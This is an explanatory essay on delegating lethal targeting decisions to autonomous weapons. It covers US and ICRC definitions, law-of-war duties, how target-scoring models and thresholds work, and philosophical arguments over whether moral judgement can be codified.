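# Delegating lethal decisions to machines: moral judgement and the settings that govern it

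## What is handed over when a machine chooses a human target

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. For more than four decades, warships have carried radar-guided guns that pick out incoming missiles and shoot them down, because no sailor could react in time, and some tanks now carry similar defences. Nearly all of these systems fire at objects, but cheap cameras and image-recognition software have since made it practical to build weapons that pick out people. Reports from the war in Ukraine describe drones that have killed soldiers this way.

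Governments, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone should use such a weapon against people. They disagree partly about what exactly the machine would be doing, which is easiest to understand by looking first at what people do when they carry out an attack themselves.

### The steps of an attack

An attack has five steps: find, identify, decide, strike and assess. US doctrine divides the same sequence into six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone crew watching a road sees a figure. Finding is noticing that somebody is there. Identifying is working out what the camera shows, such as whether the man is in enemy uniform and whether he is carrying a rocket launcher or a length of drainpipe. Deciding is a different sort of task, because the crew and its commander have to settle whether they may attack this man, here and now, and whether they should.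 He may be trying to surrender, there may be a family in the doorway behind him, or killing him may achieve nothing. Striking is releasing the weapon and guiding it to the target, and assessing is checking whom it hit.

In a large headquarters, many people share these steps and may spend days on them. Human targeting already follows set procedures, and it is still fallible. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on how staff identify and approve targets. According to the manual, carelessness at this stage can damage the strategy of the United States and its allies. Before citing that warning, Aftergood makes the plainer point that errors can kill civilians in horrific numbers.

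Machines can take over different parts of the sequence:

| | Find | Identify | Decide | Strike | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Mine | No one | Person, when laying it | Mine | No one |
| Homing missile | Person | Person | Person | Missile | Person |
| Decision-support system | Software | Software, with a person checking | Person | Person | Person, often with software |
| Autonomous weapon | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon, within limits a person set earlier | Weapon | Person, or no one |

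The land mine is an unusual case because it responds to weight, and a child weighs enough to set it off, so it doesn't really identify a target. Whoever laid it made a single decision in advance about everyone who would ever step there.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The person still makes the decision, but the software draws up the list. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command already uses it, and a memo by the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, set out to give it stable long-term funding. Some of this software changes as people use it. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that the Pentagon learn from the Army's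 XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop such tools side by side.

With an autonomous weapon, the person's contribution comes before the attack. Someone chooses the area, the time limit and the target profile (a description of the objects or people to attack), then switches the weapon on. The weapon can then attack without anyone knowing which individual it will strike.

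### Where the definitions draw the line

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation with no further action by an operator. The definition also covers weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they can fire without the operator's input.

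A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. A crew that sends a weapon after four particular tanks on a ridge has therefore chosen its targets, while a crew that sends it after any tank of that model in the valley has left the choice to the weapon.

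The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is unclear in at least one case. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and the department classes them as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. Nothing in the missile itself guarantees this, and if a careless crew fired it into a crowded sea lane, it might well home in on a ship that nobody had chosen. The category therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon, as well as on its design. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what the term "autonomous weapons" means.

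The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In its account, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes on its own when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

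Most weapons that meet one definition meet the other, and the wording that a United Nations expert group agreed in September 2026 is close to both. The clearest difference is over mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons and the Pentagon leaves out of its directive. The definitions also differ in emphasis, which matters more for what follows. The Pentagon's test is whether an operator has to act again after activation. The ICRC stresses what the user knows at the moment of activation, which is typically a description and a place.

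A weapon can be simple and still meet either definition. Schogol, who covers the Pentagon for the news site Task & Purpose, quotes Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, on a kind of weapon he believes America's adversaries are developing, which fires automatically when a sensor with AI detects movement. Such a weapon is autonomous under both definitions, but it is hardly better than a mine at identifying an enemy, because movement doesn't distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

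### What US policy requires, and whether it changed in 2026

The United States does not forbid autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, though people often assume that it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, made both points before the policy was reissued in 2023, and they still hold for the 2023 text. The department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions cover supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects, and non-lethal systems used against objects, so an autonomous weapon meant to select people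 has to go through the full review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and called for a review every year after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to ask Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would contain the risks if a rapid rewrite sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. In late July Tan was still arguing that the department's definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. The public record does not show clearly whether the department met its deadline, and the definitions given above are those of January 2023.

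In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the 2023 review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined, and lists what the committee would add to it: human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target. These are useful features of equipment, but a bill can require all of them without stating what the person is supposed to judge.

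### What the law asks of an attacker

The main rules on attacks in the law of armed conflict appear in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts its core duties as binding.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

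Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. The law does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians where possible, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

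A person who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, is protected from attack. A soldier can become hors de combat in a second by dropping a rifle.

For the crew watching the road, identifying the target meets only part of these duties. A uniform and a launcher are good evidence that the man is a combatant, but the deciding step also requires judging whether he is surrendering and whether the risk to the family in the doorway makes the attack excessive. Those answers can change while the weapon is in the air, so the duty to call off an attack can be met only if someone or something is still watching. The Pentagon's directive addresses a related problem. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request input from the operator.

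### How a model learns to score a target

Most software that identifies targets in images now relies on a trained model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers train it on examples rather than a written description of, say, a rocket launcher. They collect thousands of images, and people label each one 1 if it shows a launcher and 0 if it doesn't. The weights start out random, so the model's first outputs are random too. During training, a program feeds in an image and the model returns a number between 0 and 1, perhaps 0.62 for a photograph of a man with a drainpipe. The label on that photograph is 0, so the score is much too high. The program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, adjusts every weight very slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next image. After enough repetitions,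 the scores for launchers move toward 1 and the scores for drainpipes toward 0, and engineers test the model on images that weren't used in training.

The simplest model of this kind fits on two lines:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each x is a measurement from the image, such as the brightness of one pixel, each w is the weight on that measurement, and b is another learned number. The second line converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Current models pass the image through many layers of such sums, but training adjusts them on the same principle.

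The score measures how closely an image resembles the examples that people labelled as launchers. It is not automatically a probability, and it can be unreliable when conditions differ from those in the examples, as when a model trained on desert footage is used in snow. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats a thing as a target. The man with the drainpipe, who scored 0.62, is not a target at a threshold of 0.9, but lowering the threshold to 0.6 makes him one without any change to the model.

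Language models, the AI systems that produce answers, plans and actions in words or code, learn by a related method. They first learn to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. Their makers then train them further on examples of good and bad answers, which can also teach them to refuse certain requests.

### Three meanings of "parameter"

People who argue about changing the parameters of a military AI system may mean any of three things, with quite different consequences.

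When engineers talk about a model's settings, they usually mean its weights. Changing these means retraining the model. Because a model has so many weights, and none has a meaning of its own, no one can tell who will now be at risk by inspecting a changed weight, so people test the model to find out.

By "parameters", soldiers are more likely to mean operating settings, such as the threshold, target profile, area and time limit that people choose for a deployed system. The Department of Defense's directive uses "operational parameters" in this sense. An operator could change one in a moment, without retraining the system. The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments or target sets come to differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. Switching from tanks to people would surely count as substantial, but the directive has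 no rule for whether lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 would, so somebody has to decide.

The remaining sense is a safeguard, a trained refusal or software filter that limits what a model will do. A trained refusal is stored in the weights, so further training can weaken or remove it, while a filter is a separate program that an administrator can switch off. Both differ from a usage policy, which sets contractual rules on what the supplier's customers may do with the model but doesn't change the model itself. News reports tend to confuse safeguards with usage policies. Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic rejected changes to its Pentagon contract. The Arms Control Association wrote that these changes "removed safeguards" against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, using "safeguards" to mean contract terms.

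The June memorandum is relevant to all three. In it, the White House told national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon's directive requires evidence that an autonomous weapon can be reprogrammed quickly, so that its operators can correct faults. It also calls for protection against tampering, which is necessary because a weapon that its owner can alter quickly tempts others to alter it too.

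Two questions remain. Can a machine make the judgement the crew had to make about the man on the road? And who controls the weights, settings and safeguards that replace that judgement once the weapon operates on its own?

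## Recognising a target and judging whether to attack it

Much of the case against machine decisions rests on the claim that recognising a thing differs from judging what to do about it. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, makes this claim in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026): "AI computes; it does not judge." He argues that software compares arrays of pixels with statistical patterns, while soldiers infer intent, consider context and weigh social cues. He thinks more data and computing power will not compensate for this difference in close ground combat.

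Whether he is right depends on what judging involves. The drone crew watching the man on the road had to decide what they were looking at, whether they could lawfully attack it, and whether they should attack it then.

A classifier, a trained model that labels what a sensor picks up, helps with identification. A score of 0.95 for "rocket launcher" does not establish that an attack would be lawful. Even when the target is lawful, the crew may do better to wait, because a targeted fighter could lead them to the rest of his unit or because a ceasefire starts in an hour.

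The machine need not rely on a single score, though. Engineers can train other classifiers to detect raised hands, a rifle pointed at somebody or a child in a doorway, and a program can combine the results. They could try to train a classifier for anything that a sensor can pick up and people can label consistently. The main disagreement is over how far detecting such things can settle the legal question and the question of whether to attack now.

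Identification also shapes the decision to attack more than this division suggests. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that combining data and analysing intelligence often largely determine which targets an army hits. A commander who picks from a list does not see the targets the software left out. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) therefore recommends weighing each detected threat, in its context, against the risks of responding to it, a step that will usually involve a person.

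### Hard cases

Critics of autonomous weapons say that a machine cannot recognise a surrender because it cannot work out a fighter's intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a legal defence of such weapons, replies that the attacker has to recognise only the expression of surrender, because the First Additional Protocol protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Soldiers surrender by laying down their arms and raising their hands, ships by lowering their flags and pilots by waggling their wings. The article says that some existing autonomous platforms can recognise such gestures.

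A camera could establish that a man's hands are up and his rifle is on the ground, but someone would still have to judge whether he has stopped fighting. A surrendering man may raise only one arm because a bullet has broken the other, and a man who shouts that he surrenders may be edging towards a grenade. The law withholds protection from anyone who keeps fighting under a white flag, but an attacker can apply that rule only if he can tell that the person is still fighting.

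The legal test for a wounded fighter is whether his wounds have left him incapable of defending himself. A man with a shattered leg who keeps shooting is still a lawful target. A thermal camera could show that a wounded man is lying still, and an ordinary camera could show that his rifle is out of reach. Neither would establish whether he is unconscious or playing dead, or, if he reaches inside his jacket, whether he is reaching for a pistol or a bandage.

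People get this wrong too, and the law judges them on the information reasonably available to them at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* contrasts infantry clearing a trench, who can hear a man screaming, with the pilot of a fast jet, who has almost no chance of knowing that the last pass left someone helpless. Extending the pilot's allowance to autonomous weapons is uncomfortable, because an army could then reduce what the law expects of it by buying cheaper cameras. The article's answer is that poor sensors restrict where, when and how a commander may use the weapon. That seems right, but it means the commander has to make the judgement before anyone is wounded.

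A farmer with a rifle presents the opposite difficulty, because the classifier can be correct and the man still be protected. In many civil wars, civilians carry guns for their own safety and fighters dress like civilians. When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian, so the farmer's protection depends on whether he is using the rifle to take a direct part in the fighting. Sensors could detect where he is pointing it and whether he has fired, but they might not reveal whether he is aiming at the patrol or at a wolf behind it, or whether he mistook the patrol for bandits.

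One clear advantage of the machine is that it can wait to see what a possible target does, whereas a soldier who holds fire may be killed. Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, points out that they could "shoot second", or sacrifice themselves to spare civilians, in ways that no army could demand of its soldiers.

Suppose fighters have forced a villager to carry their ammunition. A camera might show the crate, its markings and the armed men walking ahead of him. Carrying supplies to a combat unit can count as taking a direct part in hostilities, and the legal test depends mainly on what a person does, much less on why, so it is unclear how far coercion preserves his protection. Even if he keeps that protection, the ammunition is a lawful target and his death would count as incidental harm. The evidence of coercion, such as a raid on his village the night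 before, may not be on camera. A crew that knew about the raid might well hold fire until he put the crate down, even if a lawyer had told them they could shoot.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, tells a story that shows how much more the law can permit than soldiers are willing to do. In 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountain on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Freethink recounts that a farmer spotted them early in the morning, and they expected fighters to come. Instead a girl of about five or six came out of the village with two goats and circled the team, glancing at them often. Burt (2018), in *Book review*, relates that the team realised she had a radio and was reporting their position to the Taliban. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her. She left, and fighters arrived soon afterwards.

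Burt and Stanford News (2019) both describe her as an enemy combatant under the laws of war. "Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities" would be more exact, but she was still a lawful target while she was spotting for the Taliban, whatever her age. A receiver could have picked up her transmissions, and a camera could have tracked her path and estimated her height. Software might even have concluded correctly that the law allowed killing her, but that would not have settled whether to kill a small child whom adults had presumably sent.

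Michigan Public (2018) reports that Scharre believes an autonomous weapon would have killed the girl. Whether it would have depends on the weapon. One that attacked only people carrying visible firearms would have spared her, as would one with a working rule against firing at small children. But somebody would have had to anticipate a case like hers before the mission, and whether anyone could write enough such rules is a separate problem. The story shows that being allowed to kill someone is not in itself a reason to do it, and that a weapon built to fire whenever the law allows would do things these soldiers didn't even discuss.

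In August 2009 Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, eastern Afghanistan. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

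Ramos tells the story to support human judgement, but the failure was one of identification. If the movement really had been the enemy closing in, hardly anyone would have questioned the order. Sensors could have helped, for example by showing where every friendly soldier was, and Ramos says that AI which combined the feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still have had to judge how far to trust reports that all agreed. Agreement is strong evidence only when the reports are independent. If the snipers and the gunners were watching the same figures, the second report added little to the first, and a program that treated them as separate evidence would have assigned the identification as much confidence as he did. The episode is a good argument for giving commanders better machines, but a weaker one for Ramos's conclusion that a person should have the last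 word.

### Comparing lives with military advantage

More facts would help a great deal in most of these cases, but proportionality can be hard to judge even when everyone agrees on the facts. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for that region, said the difficulty comes from comparing "unlike quantities and values". It gave two easy cases: an army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. In harder cases, the committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were unlikely to give the same relative weight to civilian injuries and military advantage, and that commanders with different backgrounds wouldn't always agree either.

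Zając separates three steps: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Different people can carry out these steps, and software already helps estimate the harm.

The American procedure appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Specialists use weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models to work out how far from the point of impact each weapon is likely to do harm. An analyst applies that radius to the planned strike and checks what civilian buildings lie inside it. If there are any, the analyst looks for ways to reduce the danger, such as a fuze that lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, a different direction of approach or a shifted aim point. If civilians are still at risk, the analyst goes on to estimate casualties, using tables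 of population density and of the harm each type of weapon does. In simplified form:

expected casualties = floor area at risk × people per unit of area × share likely to become casualties

Suppose, with invented figures, that a strike endangers 600 square metres of flats with four people per 100 square metres at night, and that the weapon would kill or injure half of them. The estimate is 600 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 12 casualties. If half the residents are out during the day, the daytime estimate is six.

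Zając describes this work as "physics, not ethics", but the estimates it produces are rough. The Joint Chiefs warn analysts and commanders not to treat the values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and add that estimates go out of date. Zając would also count people who die later because the strike cut off their power or water. He thinks staffs could allow for this by loading the locations of essential infrastructure into a weapon's memory.

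This arithmetic doesn't show whether 12 casualties are too many, because that also depends on the target. Six may be excessive if the target is one parked truck, and 12 may not be if it is the headquarters directing an offensive. The Pentagon uses a "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value", which the president or the defense secretary can set for an operation, to decide how a strike is reviewed. If the estimate exceeds the cutoff, the target becomes "sensitive" and goes through a special review. With a cutoff of ten, the night strike on the flats would need that review and the daytime strike might not.

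Military advantage has no natural unit. Zając notes that a single tank may matter little unless it blocks the road a commander has chosen for a major attack, so its value depends on a plan that cameras cannot detect. One proposal is to grade both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial and compare them on a grid. Zając objects that people will then argue about what counts as "moderate" instead of what counts as "excessive".

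Experts disagree widely about how much harm to civilians is legitimate in war. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens how much would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios. *Unreliable protection* (2020), the published study, found that neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreement. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American ones. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a co-author, said the researchers had hoped the experts would reveal what number to multiply military value by to get the permitted number of deaths, but the experts could not do so.

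Outside extreme cases, people do not agree on the right answer, so critics will struggle to prove that a machine has got it wrong, and developers have no agreed set of answers to train it on. Whoever configured an autonomous weapon would have to choose a single standard for how many lives a given military advantage justifies, and every copy of the weapon would apply it, whereas today many officers with different views each decide for themselves.

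Some conclude that proportionality should be judged by something other than a number. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would judge an army by the process it follows before an attack and by how it investigates the harm afterwards. A machine might do fairly well by that standard, since it can record every step. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, suggests approaching the principle through virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character, and it is hard to see what character a weapon could bring to the decision.

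Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* is much more confident. It proposes a look-up table that matches each target to a suitable weapon, such as an anti-tank missile for a tank or a bullet for an infantryman. It also treats harder problems, like a tank next to a kindergarten, as solvable. Matching the weapon to the target limits the damage, but the table doesn't account for the kindergarten, which makes the decision a question of proportionality.

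### Where the setting is simple

Few of the autonomous weapons now in service operate near civilian places such as kindergartens. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes the US Navy's radar-guided gun, the Phalanx, which in its automatic mode fires at incoming objects with certain altitudes, speeds and radar signatures. Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radars over hundreds of kilometres. Scharre notes that the laws of war regulate effects and don't require a human to make targeting decisions. He thinks an autonomous weapon could meet that standard today in some settings, though hardly in a crowded city.

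In a war between regular armies, a commander attacking equipment can often satisfy distinction through what *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* calls a "simple object recognition exercise". A missile flying at a warship can only be hostile, so identifying it largely settles both whether the crew may shoot it down and whether they should. A tank in open desert is almost as clear a case. Even Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean. Zając goes further and argues that weapons restricted to attacks with no appreciable risk to civilians could still take part in almost all air combat, most naval combat and some fighting on land.

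He argues more broadly that a weapon may not need to judge if a person can do so in advance. A commander might decide that destroying a particular command post justifies at most five civilian deaths, then send a weapon that breaks off the attack if it estimates more than five. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* reports growing agreement in the UN talks on autonomous weapons that people can exercise the necessary judgement before deployment.

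The judgement then depends on how long the commander's reasons for attacking stay true. In the seconds before a missile hits a ship, nothing relevant changes. A tank in the desert may stay a good target for hours, though its crew could surrender. In a town, the reasons can stop being true whenever somebody opens a door. A setting can also look simpler than it is. The Harpy, which attacks radars, can circle for up to two and a half hours, and a radar signal doesn't show whether the radar stands alone on a hill or beside a clinic. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concedes that some anti-tank weapons may attack heavy construction vehicles. The claim that machines cannot judge is therefore a weak objection to a ship's last-ditch gun but a strong one to a drone hunting people in a city.

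### Human error in the same cases

People make bad mistakes even in settings that look simple. In 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Quillette notes that the weapon was under human control and argues that a modern autonomous system could have identified the airliner almost instantly by querying it electronically. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. Ramos's platoon after twenty hours of fighting is a more realistic comparison.

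One strike the ICTY committee examined involved two kinds of error. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia. A passenger train moved onto the bridge while the bomb was in the air. The person guiding the bomb was watching a screen about five inches across and probably had less than seven or eight seconds to notice the train. The crew came round again and aimed a second bomb at the far end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and the second bomb hit it as well. At least ten people died. The committee recommended no investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the second attack involved recklessness.

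Software might well have spotted the train sooner. But a person had to judge whether the bridge still justified another bomb with a damaged passenger train on it, and that person got it wrong, or at least made a choice that the committee could not agree to excuse.

*Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), a commentary from CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre works, warns against basing rules for autonomous weapons on current technology, because opponents of a ban can answer that machines may someday outperform people. Machines are likely to improve most at detecting things like trains, rifles and raised hands. It is much less clear what would count as improvement in deciding how many deaths the destruction of a bridge would justify, because experts have no agreed answers to measure it against.

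## Whether moral judgement can be programmed or learned

Some philosophers believe that no amount of engineering would let a machine decide whether destroying a bridge justifies the deaths of the people on it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for an objection to autonomous weapons of this permanent kind. Most objections depend on faults, such as poor target recognition, that somebody may one day fix. Theirs is supposed to hold for every machine that anyone could ever build:

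1. Acting rightly in war takes moral judgement.
2. Moral judgement cannot be codified.
3. A machine can only follow code.
4. So no machine can act rightly in war.

They also have a separate argument, about acting for the right reasons, which would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly.

Codifying morality would mean stating what it requires as a finite set of rules that someone could apply without further judgement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a definition under which a person with no moral education must be able to apply the rules competently in any situation. Even a rule against shooting small children, like the one that would have protected the girl in Scharre's story, would have to cover a child carrying a bomb into a market, or a fighter of fifteen who looks ten, because the person applying it could not use common sense to fill the gaps.

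Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. In an empirical mistake, the attacker has the facts wrong, as Ramos did when his platoon fired on the wrong location. In a practical mistake, he makes a sound decision but carries it out badly, for instance by firing too late. In a moral mistake, he knows the facts and does what he meant to do, but should not have done it. The second bomb on the Serbian railway bridge was a moral mistake if the crew understood that the damaged train was still there. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers, but their argument concerns moral mistakes, which better cameras do not prevent.

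### Why rules run out

Doubts about moral rules go back at least to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part, and that judging a particular case depends on perception.

In his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason", John McDowell revived the idea that moral judgement can't be reduced to a code. He argued that however subtly someone codified a decent adult's moral outlook, cases would keep turning up in which applying the code mechanically struck us as wrong. To explain this, Margaret Little suggested that a kind person and a callous one may agree that cruelty is bad but see the same situation differently. She thinks no finite statement could capture all the context that gives a fact its moral meaning.

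Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism (the view that morality does not rest on principles), goes further. He argues that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. The humour of a remark is usually a reason to make it, but at the wrong moment it is a reason to keep quiet. In war, the terror an explosion will cause counts in its favour if the people affected are enemy troops who might surrender, but against it if they are villagers.

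Purves and colleagues need only the modest claim that applying morality takes judgement, so their argument about machines can do without Dancy's claim and draw on other philosophers. W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, believed that some duties, such as gratitude, are always in some sense binding. Philosophers now say that such duties give us pro tanto reasons, which always count but can be outweighed. Ross still saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do when these duties conflict. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that nobody could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks that right and wrong depend on a code of rules, says that people need sensitivity and judgement to apply it.

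One obvious way to handle exceptions to a moral rule is to write them into it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of someone who kills an aggressor to save his own life. A defender of principles can say that the true principle was always "killing is wrong except in self-defence". That deals with this case, but somebody still has to decide what counts as self-defence, for example when the aggressor is running away but still has his rifle.

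*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem*, a 2021 paper that draws on Wittgenstein, argues that nobody can word a rule so that it cannot be misread, and that greater precision therefore doesn't help. That argument would count equally against soldiers, who also have to read rules, yet they mostly agree about how to apply them. If the wording doesn't secure that agreement, upbringing, drill and shared habits presumably do, so it matters whether a machine could acquire anything equivalent.

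### Rules that are already written down

The law of war should be an easier test than morality because lawyers have already written it down, but Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks following it is still much harder than people realise. Schieman (2022) describes three difficulties in *LAWS and the Law*.

Some legal rules are as concrete as the computer instruction "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right", which anyone who understands it knows how to carry out. Others are closer to "treat people with respect", which applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Rules also differ in whether they forbid, require or merely permit an action. A soldier following the law has to handle all these kinds of rules together.

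The meanings of legal words also shift. The First Additional Protocol tells forces attacking at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule can be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything, depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read. What people find reasonable depends on social norms, which differ between communities. Schieman compares the problem to telling his small son not to hit people. He means something closer to "never hit anyone who isn't physically harming you", but even that leaves out cases. Saying "unless it is strictly necessary" instead would bring back the vagueness he was trying to remove.

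Finally, people apply rules in combination. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Under the US Army's 1956 field manual, this rules out assassination and offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", which a newcomer would be unlikely to guess from the original sentence. In another of Schieman's examples, the Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency wars, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, including some that appeared to be collecting the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier who sees an unmarked van stop beside a wounded man has to consider the treaty, its purpose, the local rules and what happened last time.

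None of this makes a law-abiding machine impossible. Schieman treats whether it can be built as an empirical question, and points out that one solution already exists in nature, in people. The difficulty about meanings may have shrunk since he wrote. Language models learn from their training text how people use the word "reasonable", which programmers could never define. How well the models apply it to decisions about targets has to be tested.

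### Whether the weapon has to do the judging

Acting rightly in war almost certainly takes moral judgement, but that judgement need not come from the weapon. Heller complains that people who make the moral-judgement objection assume an autonomous weapon "decides" something, which he thinks misuses the word. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on his work, replies that he underestimates how far such weapons replace human decisions. Both can be right. A program that compares a score with a threshold may not decide the way a sniper does. But if no person looks at the target, the program's output determines who dies, and any judgement has to come from whoever activated the weapon earlier.

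In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, Burri (2018) thinks that judgement made before a machine is deployed can be enough. She denies that a targeting decision is morally flawed simply because a machine made it. In a passage that Arandjelović quotes in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, she says that the machine need not be a sophisticated moral thinker, and that a conscientious commander only needs to deploy it where it can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible.

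Like Zając's proposal, this answers the objection in simple settings. In a town, though, the commander would need a list of detectable facts that together guarantee that killing someone is permissible, whatever else is going on, and that stay true until the weapon strikes. Such a list is very close to the code that McDowell thinks nobody can finish. So the claim that acting rightly takes moral judgement counts against machines only in attacks where somebody has to exercise that judgement after the weapon is switched on.

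### The pattern behind moral words

Arandjelović challenges the claim that morality cannot be codified. He thinks the rules are hard to write down because people are inconsistent, both in their own judgements from case to case and with one another. On this view, critics who reject machines because morality cannot be codified are demanding more of machines than of humans.

He is right that inconsistency would make people's actual judgements hard to codify. But McDowell's claim is about good judgement, and it could be true even of someone perfectly consistent. The experiment in which academics and officers disagreed about acceptable civilian casualties doesn't settle whether McDowell is right, since there may have been a right answer that many of them missed, or no single right answer.

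In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith start their argument from how people learn moral words. We learn that somebody broke a promise and conclude that he acted wrongly. Then we learn that he broke it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died because he broke it, we return to our original verdict. At each step, descriptive information changes our moral judgement.

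A child learns the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples, such as hitting a sister, taking a toy or telling a lie. She soon applies it to acts that nobody has ever shown her, and other speakers mostly agree with her. If wrong acts had nothing in common that a description could capture, she could only guess whether the word applied to a new case. Since children do learn the word, the acts themselves must share some pattern.

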